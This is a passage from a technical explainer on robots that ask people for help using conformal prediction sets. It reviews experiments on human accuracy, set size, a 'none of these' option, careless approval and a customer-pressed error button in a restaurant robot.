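The loss is larger for a robot that asks more. The three robots in this table all have 85% coverage.

| Right alone | Asks with right option present | Success if people are right 100% of the time | 90% | 80% |
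|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25% | 85% | 82.5% | 80% |
| 30% | 55% | 85% | 79.5% | 74% |
| 10% | 75% | 85% | 77.5% | 70% |

A better planner therefore reduces the effect of human error as well as the number of questions. The engineer could also calibrate more strictly. For the robot in the middle row to reach 85% with people who are right 90% of the time, coverage has to rise to at least 91%, because $30\% + 0.9 \times 61.1\% = 85\%$. But stricter calibration adds options to the sets, and people may choose less accurately from a longer list.

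The best evidence on how often people choose wrongly in practice comes from experiments in labelling pictures and text. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 450 people to one of three labelling tasks and to receive no help, the model's top three labels, or a conformal prediction set. The top-three sets and the conformal sets had the same coverage, which participants saw on screen in words such as "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of". Participants could still choose any label.

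| Task | Possible labels | Stated coverage | Average size of conformal set | Model's first choice right | People chose from conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds | 20 | 94% | 1.68 | 83.3% | 95% |
| Emotion in an online comment | 10 | 92% | 2.49 | 67.2% | 92% |
| Type of person, place or thing named in a sentence | 20 | 98% | 1.82 | 91.1% | 99% |

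In all three tasks, people shown conformal sets were significantly more accurate than people who were always shown three labels and people who had no help. The conformal sets were smaller on average, and people could also tell from a single-label set that the model was confident. The conformal sets had no consistent effect on speed.

The same experiment shows that people can fall far short of the perfect helper assumed in the proof. In the emotion task, the set contained the right label about 92% of the time, but people given conformal sets were right only 59.1% of the time. They therefore picked the right label in at most 64% of the cases where the set contained it, and in fewer if some of their right answers came from outside the set. With such helpers, the robot that is right alone in 30% of tasks would succeed in about 65%.

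However, a person who wants the plastic bowl knows it, so people should make far fewer errors about their own preferences than about the emotion in a stranger's comment. The labelling tasks are closer to factual questions, such as whether a bowl is safe to heat, and asking a person those questions may even do harm. In two of the three tasks, the model's first choice was right more often than people who had the model's help. On the emotion task, a robot that asked a person instead of using its model's first choice would have lost about eight points of accuracy.

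Longer lists seem to make people less accurate. When Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotion task with an average of 2.77 labels instead of 2.49, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, though that difference could be due to chance. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) provides stronger evidence, based on 194,407 answers from 2,751 people. The study paired the same pictures with label sets of many different sizes. When the right label was in the set, people chose it more often from smaller sets, except for easy pictures.

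Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) found a less favourable result in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. Their 600 participants labelled pictures from a collection with 1,000 categories. On ordinary pictures, participants were no more accurate with conformal sets, and sometimes less accurate, than with the model's first choice or its top ten with confidence scores. On pictures that the experimenters had blurred or covered in artificial snow and frost, the sets gave some advantage, especially when they were small.

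Set size may explain much of the disagreement with the 450-person trial. With 1,000 categories, about 5% of the conformal sets for ordinary pictures had more than 100 labels, too many for anyone to use. A robot with five candidates avoids this problem. The advantage on damaged pictures is encouraging for a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen, although the sets happened to keep good coverage on those pictures, which the theory does not guarantee.

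Part of the difficulty is that people must work out for themselves how to use a prediction set. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) makes this point using decision theory. With calibrated probabilities, a person can calculate which choice has the best expected result. A set containing two bowls looks the same whether the model rates one as slightly or much more likely than the other, so the best way to choose from it is not well defined. This does not matter if the person knows which bowl they want, but if they have to judge which bowl is safe, it would help to see the model's probability for each, provided those probabilities are calibrated.

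### When the right option is missing

With 85% coverage, up to 15% of the sets lack the right action, and the robot will ask a person to choose from some of those sets. Proposition 1 assumes that the person then stops the robot, which requires the person to notice that the right action is missing and the robot to accept an answer that is not on its list.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compared two designs. In the strict design, people had to choose a label from the set, so they always failed when the right one was missing. In the lenient design, they could also click "Other" and pick any of the 16 labels. The strict design gave higher accuracy at every useful error level.

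An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. At 90% coverage, 10 out of 100 sets lack the right label. If people click "Other" and find the right label in half of those cases, they gain five right answers. But if they also wrongly reject 6% of the 90 sets that do contain it, they lose up to 5.4, which can cancel out the gain.

Copying the strict design on a robot would be a mistake. A wrong label in an experiment harms no one, so a forced wrong answer counts the same as any other. But if a robot forces a person to choose between two wrong actions, it takes a wrong action when it could have stopped safely. If the person says "none of these" by mistake, the robot usually only has to ask a second question. Still, the accuracy results suggest that "none of these" should take a little more effort to choose than the other options, as long as stopping the robot stays easy.

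Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, study the harm that the strict design can cause. They count a case as harm when a person would have been right alone but is wrong because of the set. They use conformal risk control to choose a setting that keeps the frequency of this harm below a limit. Using answers from two earlier experiments, they found that settings with less harm could also have lower average accuracy.

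### Approving without checking

A person who gets many questions may start approving whichever option the robot lists first. In the kitchen trials with KnowNo, perfect answers raised the share of correct plans from 62% to 87%. If the robot had listed its options in order of confidence and the person had always approved the top one, the share would have stayed at 62%, even though the person would have answered 67 questions per 100 tasks.

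Such a habit could easily develop, because the top option was right in most of those questions.

The labelling experiments give some evidence that people trust the model too much. Zhang and colleagues report that participants tended to rely too much on the model's predictions, even when its confidence scores were poorly calibrated. Participants were also willing to pay about the same for every kind of display, regardless of which one helped them most. In the object task of Cresswell and colleagues, people who always saw three labels chose one of them 97% of the time, although the screen stated 94% coverage. People who saw conformal sets chose a label from the set 95% of the time. Their trust was close to the right level on average, but this does not show that they chose labels outside the set when the set was wrong.

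These sessions were also short, with fresh participants who labelled 16 pictures in one experiment and 50 to 100 items in the other. Cresswell and colleagues paid a bonus for accuracy and showed participants the right answer after every choice. Someone answering a robot's sixth question of the evening gets neither. An operator could test for careless approval by shuffling the options in some questions and checking whether people's answers follow the position on the list instead of the action, which would show that they have stopped reading.

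### A button for mistakes the robot does not notice

When a robot is confident but wrong, it does not ask for help, so even perfect answers would make no difference. Terashima and colleagues let the person step in. Their robot takes orders and serves food in a mock restaurant, with a language model choosing one skill at a time, much as in SayCan. If the robot picks up the wrong drink, the customer presses a button on a tablet, which signals only that something has gone wrong. The language model then uses the order and the steps so far to work out what the mistake probably was, and makes a new plan.

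In two experiments with different participants, the robot completed 21 of 38 orders (55%) without the button and 43 of 50 (86%) with it. Only eight of the 43 successes came after someone pressed the button. Without those eight, the robot would still have completed 35 of 50 orders (70%), so the button accounts for about 16 points of the 31-point gain. The other 15 points must come from differences between the two experiments, and could be due to chance.

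Thirty-six people in each experiment filled in a questionnaire. On a five-point scale, anxiety about the robot's behaviour was 3.1 without the button and 2.2 with it. Over 90% of users never pressed the button, so Terashima and colleagues suggest that having a way to intervene is itself reassuring. The lower anxiety may also be due to the robot making fewer mistakes, since it failed in 14% of drink orders in the experiment with the button and 45% in the one without.

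The button saved eight of the 15 orders that would otherwise have failed. In some of the other seven, nobody noticed the mistake, even though people at this public event watched the robot closely. Children in particular often did not press the button when the robot failed. The button would add no questions to the help rate, but it only works while somebody is paying attention, and people at home would probably watch the robot less closely and catch fewer mistakes.
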